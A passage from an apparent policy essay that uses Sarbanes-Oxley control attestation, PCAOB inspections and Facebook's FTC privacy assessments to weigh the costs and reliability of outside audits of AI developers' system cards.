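Financial controls also operate thousands of times a year, while a developer may release only a handful of major models. If a control over the release decision works all four times it is used, the auditor can be sure about those four, but a control that fails up to 44% of the time could produce the same record. Sampling is more useful for the work behind that decision, since a long system card contains hundreds of scores and each can go through the same check.

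When a company pays another firm to run its payroll or process its payments, the company's auditor must treat that firm's controls as part of the company's own. The auditor can use a report from the other firm's auditor only if it includes tests of how the controls operated, because a description alone is not evidence that they work. Anthropic could have used a similar rule for its cybersecurity tests, where it believed that its outside partner had disconnected the machines from the internet.

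Finally, an audit opinion has value because the accountants who lead US audits have passed an exam and hold a state license they can lose, and because investors can sue the firm if it did the work badly. AI safety auditing is too new to have a license of this kind. But Arthur Andersen had licensed accountants too, and the profession largely supervised itself before 2002, so Congress concluded that auditors needed outside inspection.

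### The inspector of auditors in late 2026

The PCAOB is a private nonprofit, but the SEC appoints its members and must approve its standards and budget. Under the act, the PCAOB registers the firms that audit public companies, sets the standards they follow, inspects their work, and investigates and punishes violations. It inspects firms with more than 100 public clients every year and the others at least once every three years. In each inspection, it reviews the files from some of the firm's audits.

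The PCAOB nearly disappeared in 2025, when the House Financial Services Committee voted to move its work into the SEC without giving the SEC money or fees to pay for it, according to Sherman. The Senate parliamentarian struck out the provision. The board then approved a 2026 budget of $362.1 million, 9.4% below the approved 2025 figure, according to a board member's statement, the PCAOB's *Statement in Support of the 2026 Budget*. It also cut its members' pay by roughly half, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Votes to Halve Leaders’ Pay, Cut Budget 9%* (2025). The 2027 budget is lower again, at $350 million, and still needs the SEC's approval, according to Umesh's *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027* (2026).

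The SEC has also replaced most of the board. The new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, is a retired auditor from EY, one of the largest firms that the board inspects. JD Supra's *SEC Installs New Chair and Board Members at Auditor Watchdog, PCAOB* notes that members have been replaced after past changes of administration too.

Logothetis's top priority is to change the inspections. In April 2026 he told an advisory group that inspectors should use each audit firm's internal assessments to find the clients and accounts that need the most scrutiny, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). He said the board might then inspect more audits. A new standard on how audit firms control the quality of their own work, QC 1000, is meant to support this. It takes effect on December 15, 2026, a year later than first planned. In September the board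 softened the standard, among other changes dropping a requirement for outside oversight of a firm's quality control (PCAOB, 2026). The board expects the changes to reduce costs without harming investors.

This approach resembles Section 404, since inspectors would look more closely at a firm's own controls and use the firm's assessment of them to decide which audits to examine. That will lead inspectors to the firm's worst audits if the assessment is honest. But a dishonest firm could steer them away from those audits, and the outside overseer who might have objected is no longer required. How well the approach works will depend largely on how many audits the inspectors still choose for themselves.

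Some other changes suggest a narrower role for the board. Umesh reports that it plans to concentrate enforcement on misconduct that causes demonstrable financial harm. In August it was preparing to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, according to Cohn (2026), in *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*. But in November it set up five specialized enforcement units, including one for "super intelligence", according to Bramwell (2026), in *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division*. "Super intelligence" appears to be the board's term for AI. The board is also planning guidance on its use in companies' financial reporting and in audits, according to the PCAOB's *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities*.

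The board has no current project to rewrite AS 2201, but the standard may soon apply to fewer companies. In May 2026 the SEC proposed a change that would require only about 19% of public companies to have their controls audited. Those companies account for 93.5% of the market value of publicly held shares, according to Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework*.

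## What Sarbanes-Oxley compliance has cost

Most of the argument over Sarbanes-Oxley is about the cost of attestation, which nobody can measure directly. A company pays its auditor a single fee for examining both its accounts and its controls, and the employees who test controls usually have other duties. Researchers therefore ask companies to estimate what they spend, or compare audit fees at companies that need attestation with those at companies that don't.

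### What companies pay now

Companies with less than $75 million in publicly held shares are exempt from attestation. Companies with up to $700 million in such shares are also exempt if their revenue is below $100 million. Most newly listed companies are exempt for up to five years. Many companies lose the exemption as they grow, and GAO studied how their audit fees changed afterward.

GAO found 539 companies that first became subject to attestation between 2020 and 2022, and obtained audit fees for 98 of the 102 it picked at random. The median fee increase in the year of the change was $219,000, or 13%. Fees had typically risen by $80,000 the year before, perhaps because some companies pay for an early assessment, and they rose by $47,000 the year after.

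Some of that 13% is ordinary growth, since a larger company costs more to audit anyway. To separate the two effects, GAO fitted a statistical model to the 96 companies that had revenue. In simplified form:

log(audit fee) = a + b × log(revenue) + c × (1 if subject to attestation, 0 if not) + year effect

The term *c* measures the difference in fees between companies with the same revenue in the same year, which GAO estimated at 19%. The model cannot isolate the attestation work, and every company in the sample had recently changed status, so GAO warns against applying the result to public companies in general.

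A 2023 survey of more than 500 people by the consulting firm Protiviti, cited by GAO, found that companies with more than $10 billion in revenue spent an average of about $1.8 million a year on compliance, not counting the auditor's fee. Those with revenue between $1 billion and $10 billion spent $1 million to $1.3 million. Lawrence Cunningham, who directs a corporate governance center at the University of Delaware, told the House Committee on Financial Services that the recent average was $1.6 million and 11,800 hours a year, or about the hours of six full-time employees.

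### The first-year shock and the 2007 standard

These costs are much lower than those of the first year. Before attestation began in 2004, the SEC estimated that management's own assessment would cost $91,000 per company. *SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014), a review of more than 120 studies, cites a survey in which Fortune 1000 companies reported spending an average of $5.9 million in the first year. The SEC's estimate did not cover the auditor's work, for which the agency said it had too little information, but one critic told Congress that the SEC had been wrong by a factor of 48.

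*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) avoided relying on companies' estimates by comparing similar companies just above and just below a threshold of $75 million in publicly held shares. Those above it had to comply in 2004, while those below could wait. According to Coates and Srinivasan, Iliev found that compliance raised audit fees by 86%, or about $528,000 for an average company worth $135 million. Iliev also concluded that compliance reduced the market value of small companies overall.

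This is good evidence about small companies in 2004, but it doesn't show what larger companies paid or what anyone paid later. Coates and Srinivasan argue that early figures in general overstate the lasting cost. Audit fees were rising before the act, and companies had to buy systems that would last for years. Some were catching up with a 1977 law that already required adequate controls.

The PCAOB's 2007 standard let auditors concentrate on the largest risks, do less at simpler companies and rely more on other people's tests. In a survey of financial executives for the SEC (2009), companies put their total cost at $2.87 million on average when they first complied. They expected to pay 29% less, or $2.03 million, for their next report, according to *CFO*.

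The survey is less clear about where the money went. SEC staff ranked companies' own labor as the largest cost, but a 2013 study that used the same survey put audit fees first, at $676,000 out of about $1.4 million. Not every company answered the cost questions, so the ranking may depend on which answers each analysis included.

In 2011, SEC staff studied whether to exempt more companies from attestation. They concluded that attestation had become cheaper and found no specific evidence that the savings from further exemptions would justify the loss of investor protection, according to Claims Journal.

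Jenny McCallen and three other accounting professors found less improvement. Their post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog compares companies on either side of the $75 million line from 2004 to 2015. Companies with attestation had audit fees about 50% higher and overheads about 25% higher. Both gaps shrank in 2009 and 2010, then returned to roughly their early size in 2011, after regulators began pressing auditors to test controls more thoroughly.

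The two accounts are closer than they look. Coates and Srinivasan report that by 2012, companies worth less than $10 billion paid an average of $350,000 for attestation, or about 30% of the total audit fee. Attestation therefore added about 43% to the rest of the fee, which is not far from McCallen's 50%. Costs fell well below their first-year peak, but attestation remained a large part of the audit bill, especially for small companies.

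### What exempt companies saved and lost

Congress made the exemption for companies below $75 million permanent in 2010. *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption* (Ge, Koester and McVay, 2017) estimated that exempt companies saved $388 million in audit fees between 2007 and 2014. It also estimated two costs from companies that wrongly reported effective controls. Their operating performance was $719 million lower because they didn't fix their weaknesses, and a $935 million fall in their market value was delayed.

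The researchers had to infer which companies had misreported. According to a summary by Free Writings (2018), they estimated that 9.3% of the exempt companies claiming effective controls actually had ineffective ones, and that attestation by an auditor would have lowered this to 5.8%. By these estimates, attestation would prevent fewer than half of the false reports.

Adding the two losses would overstate the harm, because the $935 million is mostly a transfer between investors. When a share price falls late, people who sold in the meantime gain roughly what the buyers lose. It is better to compare the $719 million loss with the $388 million in savings, but the savings leave out the time of the companies' own staff. If attestation adds as much in internal staff costs as it does in audit fees, the savings double to $776 million, which is about the same as the loss.

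Shareholders of every exempt company save a little, but shareholders of the companies that misreport lose a lot and usually can't tell in advance that they own one.

An exemption also changes how companies near the cutoff behave. Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2007), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that some companies had an incentive to stay small. Cunningham gives examples of how they can do this, such as buying back shares or borrowing instead of issuing new shares.

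### Critics and defenders in 2025

Three of the four witnesses at the June 2025 House hearing mainly criticized the cost of attestation, according to Thomson Reuters' *House Panel Revisits Sarbanes-Oxley as Smaller Companies Cite Rising Burdens*. Thomson Reuters expected the SEC's leadership to exempt more companies, and the SEC proposed doing so in May 2026.

Frank Watanabe, who runs Arcutis Biotherapeutics, told the House Committee on Financial Services that the company had spent about $11 million on attestation since 2021. Arcutis has 350 employees, develops treatments for skin diseases and has yet to make a profit. Its audit fee roughly doubled when it lost its exemption, reaching $2.2 million in 2024, and outside help with controls cost another $500,000 a year. The fee increase and the outside help add up to about $1.6 million a year, or $8 million over five years, so the $11 million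 presumably includes other spending, such as staff time.

Arcutis lost its exemption because its market value passed $700 million, regained it two years later when its share price fell, and then lost it again. It kept paying for its control systems throughout because it expected to need them. Watanabe suggested averaging a company's value over a year, which would reduce this problem without changing who ultimately has to comply.

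Abigail Allen, an accounting professor at Brigham Young University, and colleagues studied young companies that spend heavily on research and do not yet generate cash. After Sarbanes-Oxley, these companies' research spending, relative to their size, fell by 9% to 12% and their patent filings fell by 6%. They also moved toward safer projects. Allen thinks compliance took money from research and centralized controls were poorly suited to exploratory work. The team found no offsetting improvement in the companies' financial reporting.

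John Coates, the Harvard law professor who co-wrote the 2014 review, replied that Allen's study also found better reporting at mature companies. According to the review, US corporate investment began to decline by 1999, before the act, and small companies that did not need attestation also cut back, so the act may not fully explain the effect on research. But the comparison with small companies covers those near the $75 million line, and some of Allen's young companies were large, so it does not show whether the act reduced research at the larger ones.

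Cunningham called the burden "both heavy and growing". Cunningham's evidence for growth includes a change in average costs in Protiviti's surveys from $1.338 million in 2016 to $1.339 million in 2018, which is a fall after inflation. Protiviti told GAO that companies' own costs stayed fairly flat from 2016 to 2023. *Testimony of John C. Coates IV* (2025) states that audit fees were nearly flat after inflation from 2012 to 2021, and flat or lower in the following two years.

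Some companies have seen much larger increases. A member of one company's audit committee told GAO that its auditor spent 3,000 hours testing controls in 2012 and 8,000 in 2024. The audit fee rose from about $900,000 to $3 million. The member blamed the increase on the PCAOB's demands rather than the company's growth. PCAOB officials replied that the standard had not changed since 2007 and that they had applied it consistently.

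The witnesses also disagreed about how much of the cost is compulsory. Coates pointed out that a company may leave a weakness unfixed if it tells investors, and that 10% to 20% of public companies report material weaknesses. Cunningham answered that the auditor must still carry out the required tests and that companies feel great pressure to cooperate. Both are right, because a company can decline to buy a better control but can't decline the audit if it is subject to attestation. Coates added that investors and lenders would still want evidence of good controls if Congress repealed the act, so repeal would not save the whole cost.

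### The same sums at an AI developer

No AI developer has published an estimate of what Sarbanes-Oxley-style checks on its system cards would cost. Financial compliance costs give a rough sense of scale, and the calculations below are illustrations rather than forecasts.

Suppose a large developer has $20 billion in annual revenue and a small open-weight developer, which publishes its models for anyone to download, has $20 million. For the large company, the table uses Protiviti's $1.8 million and the $3 million audit fee that the committee member described to GAO. For the small one, it uses the $700,000 that single-location companies in the Protiviti survey spent on average, plus GAO's median fee increase of $219,000.

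| | Large developer | Small open-weight developer |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed annual revenue | $20 billion | $20 million |
| The company's own work | $1.8 million | $700,000 |
| Outside auditor | $3 million | $219,000 |
| Total as a share of revenue | 0.024% | 4.6% |
| Share if everything costs ten times as much | 0.24% | 46% |

The last row covers the case where AI checks are much more expensive. They might be, because companies already kept accounts before 2002, while an AI developer may have to build the records that link each score to a test run and a model version. Even at ten times the price, the large developer would spend about a quarter of one percent of its revenue. The small developer could not afford ten times the price, and even at the ordinary price it might have to employ several fewer engineers.

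A small developer could reduce the bill by claiming less. Auditors have less to check if its card has 20 test results instead of several hundred, and they have no monitoring system to inspect if it runs no service of its own. But the savings would also reward the developer for telling readers less.

### Time and staff before a release

For a large developer, time is a tighter limit than money. Suppose an auditor needed the 8,000 hours that the committee member described and had six weeks between the end of training and the release. One person working 40 hours a week works 240 hours in that time, so the audit would need about 33 full-time people, compared with four if the work were spread over a year.

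| Hours of work | People needed over a year | Over 12 weeks | Over 6 weeks | Over 2 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 1.5 | 6 | 13 | 38 |
| 8,000 | 4 | 17 | 33 | 100 |
| 11,800 | 6 | 25 | 49 | 148 |

The first two rows use the auditor's hours from GAO's interview, and the last uses Cunningham's average for a company's own compliance work. These figures all come from financial reporting, so they show how deadlines affect staffing but can't be used to estimate how many hours a system card needs.

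The large developer could easily pay for the hours. If the additional 5,000 hours explain the whole rise in the committee member's audit fee, each cost about $420, and at that rate 8,000 hours would cost about $3.4 million. Finding the people would be harder, because they would need to understand how AI tests work, and some would need to know about biological weapons or computer security. They would also have to be independent of the developer, which rules out many of those who know its systems best. If two developers planned releases for the same month, they would compete for the same specialists.

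Delaying the release would ease the shortage but could cost far more than the audit. If a new model would raise the large developer's revenue by 5%, each week of delay would cost it about $19 million in sales, or about $115 million over six weeks. The developer would therefore have a strong reason to press the auditor to finish early.

However, much of the work can be done before the model is finished. An auditor can check who can change test records, how staff approve scores, and whether the test machines are offline. If three-quarters of the 8,000 hours went into such checks during the year, eight or nine people could do the remaining 2,000 hours of work in the weeks before release.

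### Several releases a year

A public company gets one opinion a year on its controls, but AI developers release models more often than that. Anthropic published at least seven system cards between February and November 2026, and the ones for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 came out less than two weeks apart. Six-week audits of those two models would have overlapped for at least a month.

Auditing every card from scratch at 8,000 hours each would take 56,000 hours for seven releases, or 28 people working all year. Sharing the common checks changes this considerably. If *F* is the number of hours spent on controls that all releases share, *V* the number for each release and *n* the number of releases, then:

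total hours = F + n × V

If shared controls take 6,000 hours and each release takes another 2,000, seven releases take 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people. Sharing controls saves work only if they stay the same between releases. Financial executives told GAO that auditors must test new compliance technology in its first year, which raises costs before any savings arrive. A developer that rebuilds its testing software every few months could keep paying those first-year costs.

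### Fixed costs and small developers

CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Debt-Equity Choice When Securities Regulations are Scaled by Equity Values* (2016) notes that Section 404's costs are particularly burdensome for small firms because part of them is fixed. In the table above, the small developer pays less than a fifth as much as the large one but has a thousandth of its revenue. If both had to meet the same requirements, those requirements might help the large developer by deterring new competitors.

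Congress and the SEC responded by exempting small companies, which makes sense for accounts because a fraud at a small company generally costs investors less in total. An AI developer's revenue is a much weaker guide to the harm its model could do. Once a small developer has published a model's weights, anyone can keep and modify a copy, and the developer cannot withdraw the model if its safety claims turn out to be wrong. A rule could instead exempt models that lack dangerous capabilities, but someone would first have to test each model and report the result accurately.

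## How often Sarbanes-Oxley reports have given warning of misstatements

Attestation is worth its cost only if the reports on controls are usually right, or if the work behind them makes the accounts better. Researchers have mostly tested the reports by finding companies that corrected accounts they had already published (a restatement) and checking what each company had reported about its controls while the accounts were wrong. In most cases, the company had called its controls effective.

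### What companies had reported before they restated

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?*, studied only restating companies whose errors they could link to control weaknesses that existed at the time, so every company in the sample had a weakness to report. Only 32.4% had reported one in the period when their accounts were wrong, and this share had declined over the years.

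The same researchers and Biyu Wu later examined 659 companies that restated between November 2004 and the end of 2010. According to the American Accounting Association's *Now further reason for doubt about SOX 404*, 134 of them, or 20%, had reported a material weakness beforehand. This share is lower than in the earlier study mainly because the sample includes companies with no known weakness. Of the 525 that gave no warning, 314 admitted a weakness when they restated and 211 did not. Without those 211, the share rises to 134 out of 448, or 30%. The small remaining gap could be due to the different years covered.

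Leaving out the 211 may be too generous, though. GAO lists a restatement that corrects a material error as a sign of weak controls, so many of those companies probably had a weakness they never admitted. If they all did, 20% is the better figure.

In a newer study, *The effectiveness of the auditor's opinion on the internal controls*, Radu and Segalin Zanella (2022) found a similar result. They compared 53 companies that restated with 53 that did not, using reports from 2005 to 2018. All were large enough to need attestation. Auditors had given an adverse opinion to 34% of the restating companies while the accounts were wrong or in the year before. The other 66% had a favorable opinion, which the auditor revised after the problem became public, according to GAO. Among the companies that did not restate, the adverse-opinion rate was 28.3 percentage points lower, or about 5.7%.

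Those percentages represent 18 and 3 of the 53 companies. With so few companies, the 34% has a margin of error of about 13 points, so it can't show whether auditors have improved since Rice and Weber's study.

Companies are much better at identifying weaknesses in hindsight, so most investors read about a weakness after they already knew that the accounts were wrong. Management cited ineffective controls in 93 of the 100 restatements from 2022 and 2023 that GAO examined. GAO also cites a 2024 report by the Center for Audit Quality, which represents audit firms. The Center's report found that 97% of the control reports issued within a year of a material restatement disclosed a weakness, but that adverse reports did not predict restatements.

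### Warnings of fraud

Most restatements correct honest mistakes. GAO found that about 3% of restatements issued from 2013 to 2022 involved fraud, and that the share was 7% among material restatements.

Donelson, Ege and McInnis (2015) therefore studied fraud separately in *Internal Control Weaknesses and Financial Reporting Fraud*. They collected 14,093 audit opinions on companies' controls from late 2004 to 2007, of which 1,488 were adverse, and 127 frauds that came to light from 2005 to 2010. The fraud cases were government enforcement actions and settled lawsuits that alleged intent, so courts did not necessarily find that fraud had occurred. They counted an opinion as a warning only if the company filed it at least a week before the fraud became public. The average gap was about 17 months.

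Auditors had reported a material weakness before 36 of the 127 frauds, or 28%, according to the American Accounting Association (2017). Only about one opinion in ten was adverse, so this is more than would be expected by chance. Donelson and colleagues also matched companies that had adverse opinions with similar companies that had clean ones. Fraud came to light within three years after 2.49% of the adverse opinions and 0.92% of the clean ones, so it was 2.7 times as likely after an adverse opinion. However, more than 97% of the companies that received an adverse opinion had no known fraud in that time.

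Weaknesses that affected the whole company, such as poorly trained accountants or unreliable senior managers, predicted fraud, but weaknesses confined to one process, such as recording inventory, did not. Auditors had issued an adverse opinion during 27 of the frauds, but the weakness was in the same area as the fraud in only five of them. More than 90% of all the cases implicated the chief executive or the finance chief, who can order staff to ignore a control in any area. An auditor of an AI developer might likewise learn more by finding out who can overrule the safety staff than by checking any one test procedure.

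People other than auditors uncover most frauds. Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), traced who exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Nearly all of these cases predate attestation, so they don't show how well it works.

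A 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners had similar results. Tips exposed 43% of its cases, and more than half of the tips came from employees. External auditors found 3% of the cases. Most of the cases were thefts by staff, which are often too small for an audit of the accounts to catch. According to GAO, the examiners named a lack of internal controls as the main cause of 32% of the frauds and the override of existing controls as the cause of 19%.

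### What a clean report tells a reader

Suppose an investor thinks there is a 30% chance that a company has a material weakness, perhaps because it is growing fast and has few accountants. The company then publishes a clean report on its controls.

Out of 1,000 such companies, 300 would have a weakness. At Rice and Weber's rate of 32.4%, 97 of them would report it and 203 would publish a clean report. If 2% of the 700 companies with sound controls wrongly reported a weakness, the other 686 would publish clean reports. Companies with a weakness would then account for 203 of the 889 clean reports, so a clean report lowers the investor's estimate only from 30% to about 23%.

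In general, if *p* is the chance of a weakness before reading the report, *d* is the share of weaknesses that companies report and *f* is the false-alarm rate, then:

chance of a weakness after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

| Chance before reading | After a clean report | After an adverse report |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 22.8% | 87% |
| 10% | 7.1% | 64% |
| 5% | 3.5% | 46% |

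The 2% false-alarm rate is an assumption, but it hardly affects the result for clean reports. Using Radu and Segalin Zanella's 5.7% instead would raise the 22.8% only to 23.5%, though it would lower the 87% for adverse reports to 71%. Even 5.7% may be too high, because a company that received an adverse opinion and never restated may still have had a real weakness that didn't cause an error.

An adverse report is therefore much stronger evidence than a clean one. A clean report would lower the investor's estimate from 30% to 5% only if companies reported about 88% of their weaknesses.

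### Errors that never lead to a restatement

These calculations use a detection rate from companies that restated, where controls and audits had already failed. If an auditor finds a weakness and the company corrects its figures before publishing them, no restatement follows and the company never enters the sample. The sample also leaves out cases where a manager decides against fraud because someone would check the entry.

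The effect on the detection rate could be large. Imagine 100 companies with a material weakness, 60 of which report it. Reporting leads most of the 60 to repair the control and recheck their accounts, so only six (10%) later restate. Of the 40 that report nothing, 12 (30%) restate. A researcher who starts from the 18 restatements would find that six of those companies, or 33%, had reported their weakness, when 60% of all the companies with a weakness had done so. At a 60% detection rate, a clean report would lower the investor's estimate from 30% to about 15%.

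The numbers in this example are invented, but data on auditors' first opinions suggest that the problem is real. Audit Analytics' *SOX 404 Disclosures* (2022) reports that auditors examining a company's controls for the first time in 2021 gave an adverse opinion 28.4% of the time. If auditors reported only 32.4% of weaknesses and raised false alarms 2% of the time, about 87% of those companies would have had a material weakness. That is possible but seems high, so auditors probably catch more than a third of the weaknesses at companies they are examining for the first time.

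Restatement studies can also make auditors look too good. If nobody discovers a misstatement, the company doesn't restate, and the auditor's failure to report the company's weakness goes uncounted. Companies that admit a weakness may attract closer scrutiny, which makes a restatement more likely and adds to the number of apparent successes. Nobody knows the net effect of these biases.

A better test of prevention is whether companies with attestation have fewer errors than they would have had without it. *Restatements by SOX 404 Issuers* (Audit Analytics, 2009) found that the restatement rate after a clean report was 46% higher at companies where only management had assessed the controls than at companies where an auditor had also done so. If attestation caused the whole difference, it prevented about a third of the restatements that companies with it would otherwise have had. But the companies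 without it were generally smaller, and smaller companies tend to have weaker controls.

The SEC's figures for 2014 to 2016, which GAO reproduces, show how hard it is to separate the effect of attestation from the effects of company size and age.

| Type of company | Attestation required? | Average share with a material restatement each year |
|---|---|---|
| Newly listed ("emerging growth") | No | 4.0% |
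| Other companies with less than $75 million in public shares | No | 2.5% |
| $75 million to $700 million | Yes | 2.7% |
| $700 million or more | Yes | 1.5% |

Newly listed companies restated most often and the largest companies least often, which fits the case for attestation. However, the smallest companies restated slightly less often than the mid-sized ones, even though only the mid-sized ones had an auditor's opinion on their controls. This may be because auditors who test controls find more errors, which increases restatements even if the accounts are no worse. GAO had earlier found that companies exempt from attestation generally restated more often than other companies from 2005 to 2011.

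In 2020 the SEC exempted companies with less than $100 million in revenue from audits of their internal controls, which allowed a fairer comparison. *Financial Reporting Consequences of Exempting Low-Revenue Issuers*, by McCallen, Schmardebeck and colleagues, compared the newly exempt companies with others just above the revenue limit, before and after the change. It found no evidence that the exempt companies developed more material weaknesses or misstatements. Few of these companies chose to keep paying for the audit.

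This is the strongest evidence against a large preventive effect because it compares changes at similar companies, but it has limits. The companies had already built controls to satisfy an auditor, and those controls may take years to decay. Many low-revenue companies, such as drug developers, also have little revenue to misstate. And auditors who no longer test the controls may find fewer of the weaknesses and misstatements that the researchers counted.

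There is better evidence that attestation gets companies to fix problems. As the section on costs described, Ge and colleagues linked unfixed weaknesses at exempt companies to lower profits. Audit Analytics also found that auditors gave adverse opinions in 5.8% of all their reports in 2021, far below the 28.4% for first reports. Some of that difference arises because companies are young when they get their first report, but the most obvious explanation is that many companies fix what the auditor finds. The fixes don't always last, though. *Failed Remediation of Material Weaknesses* (Imdieke, 2016) found that companies later restated their accounts for 18.5% of the years in which they had reported fixing a weakness.

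This evidence fits a modest preventive effect better than a large one or none. Prevention would also be hard to measure for system cards, because a wrong score caught before publication does not appear in the public change log, while a developer with poor checks may have to publish several corrections. Developers could make prevention measurable by recording every error their checks catch in drafts and letting an auditor see the list.

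### How often inspectors find audits deficient

PCAOB inspections provide evidence about audit quality that doesn't depend on restatements. Inspectors count how many of the audit files they review lack enough evidence to support the auditor's opinion. Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* gives the rates at the four largest firms for 2020 and 2021, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) gives the remaining rates.

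| Year of inspection | Share of the four firms' inspected audits with serious deficiencies |
|---|---|
| 2020 | 12% |
| 2021 | 16% |
| 2022 | 26% |
| 2023 | 26% |
| 2024 | 20% |
| 2025 | 8% |

Among the Big Four, 2025 audit deficiency rates ranged from 5% at Deloitte and EY to 13% at KPMG, according to *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026). The next two firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had much higher rates, at 34% and 33%. For all the firms it inspected, the PCAOB reported a rate of 39% in 2024, down from 46% in 2023. Its staff saw further improvement across a broad range of firms in 2025, according to *Audit Deficiency Rates Getting Better, PCAOB Says* (Bramwell, 2026).

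These rates don't measure how often company accounts are wrong. The PCAOB's (2026) inspection report on Deloitte cautions that a deficient audit does not necessarily mean that the accounts are wrong or that the company has an undisclosed weakness. The auditor may have reached the right opinion with too little evidence. The inspected audits are also not a random sample. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* warns that inspectors focus on selected audits and risk areas, so the results may not represent a firm's work as a whole or be comparable from year to year.

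EY improved especially sharply. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* reported that inspectors found serious deficiencies in 18 of 64 inspected EY audits in 2024 and three of 64 in 2025. The CLS Blue Sky Blog article gave a one-in-6,000 chance of such a drop happening by chance, and raised the possibility that the inspectors had become more lenient after the SEC replaced most of the board and cut its budget.

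The argument is partly based on the dates of the reports. The reports on all four firms had the same date a year earlier, but in 2026 those on KPMG and Deloitte were dated May 21, PwC's June 12 and EY's July 22. Audit firms may challenge draft findings before publication, so the delays could mean that PwC and EY persuaded the board to drop some of them. The article describes this as speculation because the process is confidential. The firms may instead have improved. The rate in 2020 was 12%, so 8% is less unusual than the comparison with 26% suggests. A company's audit committee could help settle the matter by asking its auditor for the draft findings, which the firm is free to share.

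Lenient inspections could also lead auditors to miss more weaknesses. DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, found that when inspectors criticized more control audits, auditors later issued more adverse opinions. The additional opinions went to clients that deserved them, so auditors were not just protecting themselves by issuing adverse opinions to everyone. Audit fees also rose.

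*Why do Auditors Fail to Report Material Weaknesses in Internal Controls?*, by Aobdia, Choudhary and Sadka, uses the board's confidential data to study why restatements often come without a warning. One significant reason was that the auditor had failed to identify the controls that mattered, so careful testing of the others did not help. An auditor of an AI developer could easily make the same mistake. For example, Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off in its contractors' chats, but an auditor who tested them only on the public service would have found them working.

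### Incentives to keep quiet

Auditors and managers also have reasons not to look for a weakness or report one. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed outside capital, were larger, used one of the largest audit firms, or paid their auditor more for non-audit work. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the auditor or management had recently changed. New managers can blame a weakness on their predecessors, and a new auditor doesn't have to explain a clean opinion it gave the year before.

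These are correlations, and some have innocent explanations. For example, a weakness at a large company has to threaten a larger error before it counts as material. But the pattern also fits the incentives of companies and auditors. A company that is about to sell shares or borrow money loses more from bad news, and an auditor loses more by angering a client that also pays it for other services. Auditors can't sell their clients most kinds of consulting, but they can still sell some services, such as tax work.

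Audit firms have told researchers that clients punish them for reporting weaknesses. CFO Dive describes a study of 885 offices at 358 US audit firms from 2004 to 2016 that supports this complaint. One of the researchers, Rowe, said that many auditors already considered the risk of retaliation in their daily decisions.

A client's good reputation may also influence auditors who feel no such pressure. *The two sides of corporate social responsibility* reports that auditors gave fewer adverse opinions to companies with misstated accounts when the companies had a record of socially responsible activities. This may be because auditors unconsciously look for evidence that confirms their trust in a client. AI developers known for taking safety seriously could benefit from the same bias.

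Companies that had warned investors often fared worse after a restatement than those that had not. In Rice, Weber and Wu's study, companies that had warned were about 6% more likely to face SEC action, 5% to 10% more likely to face class-action lawsuits, 15% to 26% more likely to lose a top executive, and 6% to 9% more likely to change auditors. The researchers controlled for the size and length of the misstatement and for the stock market's reaction, and found a similar pattern where the misstatement seemed deliberate. According to the American Accounting Association, they think a warning makes it harder for managers to claim they didn't know about the problem.

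This does not prove that companies do better by not disclosing weaknesses, since the comparison leaves out those that reported a weakness, fixed it and never had to restate. Lawyers writing for Global Compliance News also warned companies not to use the study as a guide, because the SEC would probably take action against anyone who knowingly hid a weakness. But the SEC would first have to discover that they knew, and a company that never looks hard for weaknesses will know of fewer.

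Frontier AI developers have several of the traits that Rice and Weber's study associated with not reporting control weaknesses. Many are large and need a great deal of outside capital, and an auditor might also hope to sell them model testing or security work. A rule for system cards could treat developers more leniently if they report and fix a weakness early, and reserve the heaviest penalties for those that knew of a weakness and did not report it. Such a rule would still be hard to enforce. Rice, Weber and Wu recommend stricter enforcement of Sarbanes-Oxley but concede that reporting on controls involves so much judgment that it is difficult to show when a company has broken the law.

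## Certified privacy and platform reports under Facebook's FTC orders and the EU Digital Services Act

Regulators have also required outside checks on privacy and online safety, areas that have no equivalent of accounting rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, has had Facebook under an order requiring such checks since 2012. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act has required the largest online platforms to pay for yearly audits since 2023. The claims under review, such as a company's claim that it protects its users' privacy, resemble the claims in a system card more than revenue figures do.

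### PwC's privacy assessments

The FTC accused Facebook of telling users they could keep information private and then repeatedly allowing others to see it. Facebook settled, and the FTC (2012) approved the final order in August 2012. The order barred Facebook from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required a comprehensive privacy program. An independent third party had to assess the program within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years, according to *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order*, a summary by the US privacy group EPIC.

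Facebook hired PwC to test the controls in its privacy program and give an opinion on whether they worked. In a letter to the FTC, Facebook (2015) explained that nine "assertions" defined the program and that 61 controls supported them.

One of these assessments covered the two years from February 12, 2015. In December 2015, Facebook's executives learned that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had misappropriated users' data. They did not tell the affected users at the time, and it is unclear from PwC's report whether they told PwC, according to CBS News. The data came from 87 million people, according to EPIC (2018).

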